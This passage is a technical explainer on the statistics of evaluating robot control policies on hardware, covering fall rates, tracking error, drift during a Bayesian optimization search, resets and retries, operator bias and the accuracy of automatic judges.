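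Comparing policies is just as difficult. If one policy falls in 5% of trials and another in 10%, the better policy will have fewer falls over ten trials each only 48% of the time. They will tie 35% of the time, and the worse policy will look better 18% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 430 trials per policy. At two minutes per trial, that is more than 14 hours per policy, or over 700 hours for all 50 candidates.

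A surrogate model reduces the problem somewhat, because it combines results from similar weights. The trials also don't have to be spread evenly. Testing each of the 50 candidates five times would take 250 trials, and another 240 would allow 80 more for each of the best three. At a fall rate of 10%, the standard error for these three would be about 3.4 points. That is still too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 10% reliably, but it is enough to identify a policy that falls 30% of the time but did well in its first five trials by chance.

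### Tracking error and current draw

Recording whether the robot fell gives only a yes-or-no result per trial, whereas tracking error measures how well it walked. Suppose a policy's average error is 0.20 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between trials. About ten trials per policy give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a policy with an error of 0.16. Distinguishing it from one with an error of 0.18 takes about 36 trials per policy.

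The robot may record its speed thousands of times in a trial, but these measurements aren't independent, because starting on a slippery patch or with a badly calibrated sensor affects the whole trial.

Current draw is also continuous and easy to record, but it depends on battery voltage. A robot that uses 200 watts draws 8 amperes at 25 volts and 9.1 amperes at 22 volts, so a candidate tested on a nearly empty battery could appear 14% worse with the same gait. Multiplying current by voltage and adding up the result over the trial gives the energy used, which avoids this error.

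Neither measure shows how close a policy comes to falling. The largest body tilt in each trial would give some warning, but a search that minimized tilt might favour a stiff, slow walk, so tilt works better as a check on the final candidates than as the only outer metric.

### When the robot changes during the search

Over 17 hours of trials, a robot's battery voltage falls, its motors heat up, its joints loosen and its rubber feet wear down. Soft robots can change even faster. Zwane and colleagues saw their robot's resting shape shift within minutes when they left it in one position.

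Such drift is a particular problem for Bayesian optimization because the search tends to test more promising weights later. If the robot gets worse over time, these weights look worse than they are. If its joints move more freely once warm, early candidates look worse than they are.

Running the same reference policy at regular intervals makes the drift visible. In this invented example, the robot's tracking gets worse during the search:

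| Candidate | Measured error | Reference policy at about the same time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.190 | 0.200 | −0.010 |
| 45th | 0.200 | 0.230 | −0.030 |

The 5th candidate has the lower error, but the 45th improves more on the reference. With ten trials per average and the same variation as before, this reversal could be due to chance. Fitting a smooth curve through all the reference results would be less noisy than using only the nearest one. Ten reference sessions of ten trials each would add more than three hours. The two candidates should then run again on the same day, in alternating trials.

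A reference policy may also miss drift that affects only some candidates. A weak battery might hardly affect a reference policy that walks gently but leave a faster policy short of motor power. Charging the battery to the same level and warming up the motors before each session reduces the drift. The surrogate can also take time as an input, but only two of the 110 hardware papers in Stenger and colleagues' review use a time-varying method.

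### The test course and the operator

The test course also affects which weights score best, as the simulated disturbances did in Yeganegi and colleagues' search. In a straight, dry corridor, terms that help with turning or slipping don't improve the score, so the search can drop them. A course with only left turns could favour a lopsided gait.

Resets can also make a test easier. In *ENPIRE*, some resets put the robot at the start of the hardest step, such as just before it inserts a pin. This saves time during training, but a score from that position doesn't measure whether the robot can get there by itself. The paper also counts a trial as a success if the robot succeeds within a fixed number of retries, eight in its experiments. The attempts aren't independent, because the robot can react to its earlier failures, but if they were, a 44% chance of success on each would give a 99% success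 rate. Recovering from mistakes is part of what the researchers wanted to measure, but the score would be misleading for a task that allows only one attempt.

The person running the trials can unintentionally affect the results. In the ball-and-cup task, the arm repeats a fixed motion without tracking the ball, so it can't correct if the ball is still swinging at the start. Muratore and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to the starting position caused some of the unexpected failures with fixed randomization.

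With a walking robot, the operator often has to decide when to step in. Stepping in early may prevent a fall that would have counted against the robot, or end a run that it would have completed. If the score averages the error only up to the intervention, stopping early can even improve the score. A fixed limit on body tilt and a rule that every intervention counts as a fall make the results more comparable. It also helps if the operator doesn't know which candidate is running.

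Repeating only the disappointing tests causes a similar bias. A robot that falls in 10% of trials has a 35% chance of completing ten trials without a fall. If the operator blames any fall on a bad start and replaces the whole set with one new set, the chance of reporting no falls rises to 58%. The agents in *ENPIRE* had to insert pins successfully 50 times in a row. A policy with a 95% success rate has an 8% chance of doing this in a given set of 50 trials, but if it keeps going until it has such a streak, it needs about 240 trials on average.

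An automatic judge would apply the same rule every time, but it can be inaccurate. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark of robot-arm tasks on which the best of 13 AI judges averaged 77% accuracy across successes and failures. If a judge identified 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, policies with true success rates of 90% and 95% would score about 72% and 74%, so telling them apart would take even more trials. Falls should be easier to judge, because the robot's tilt sensor can detect most of them.
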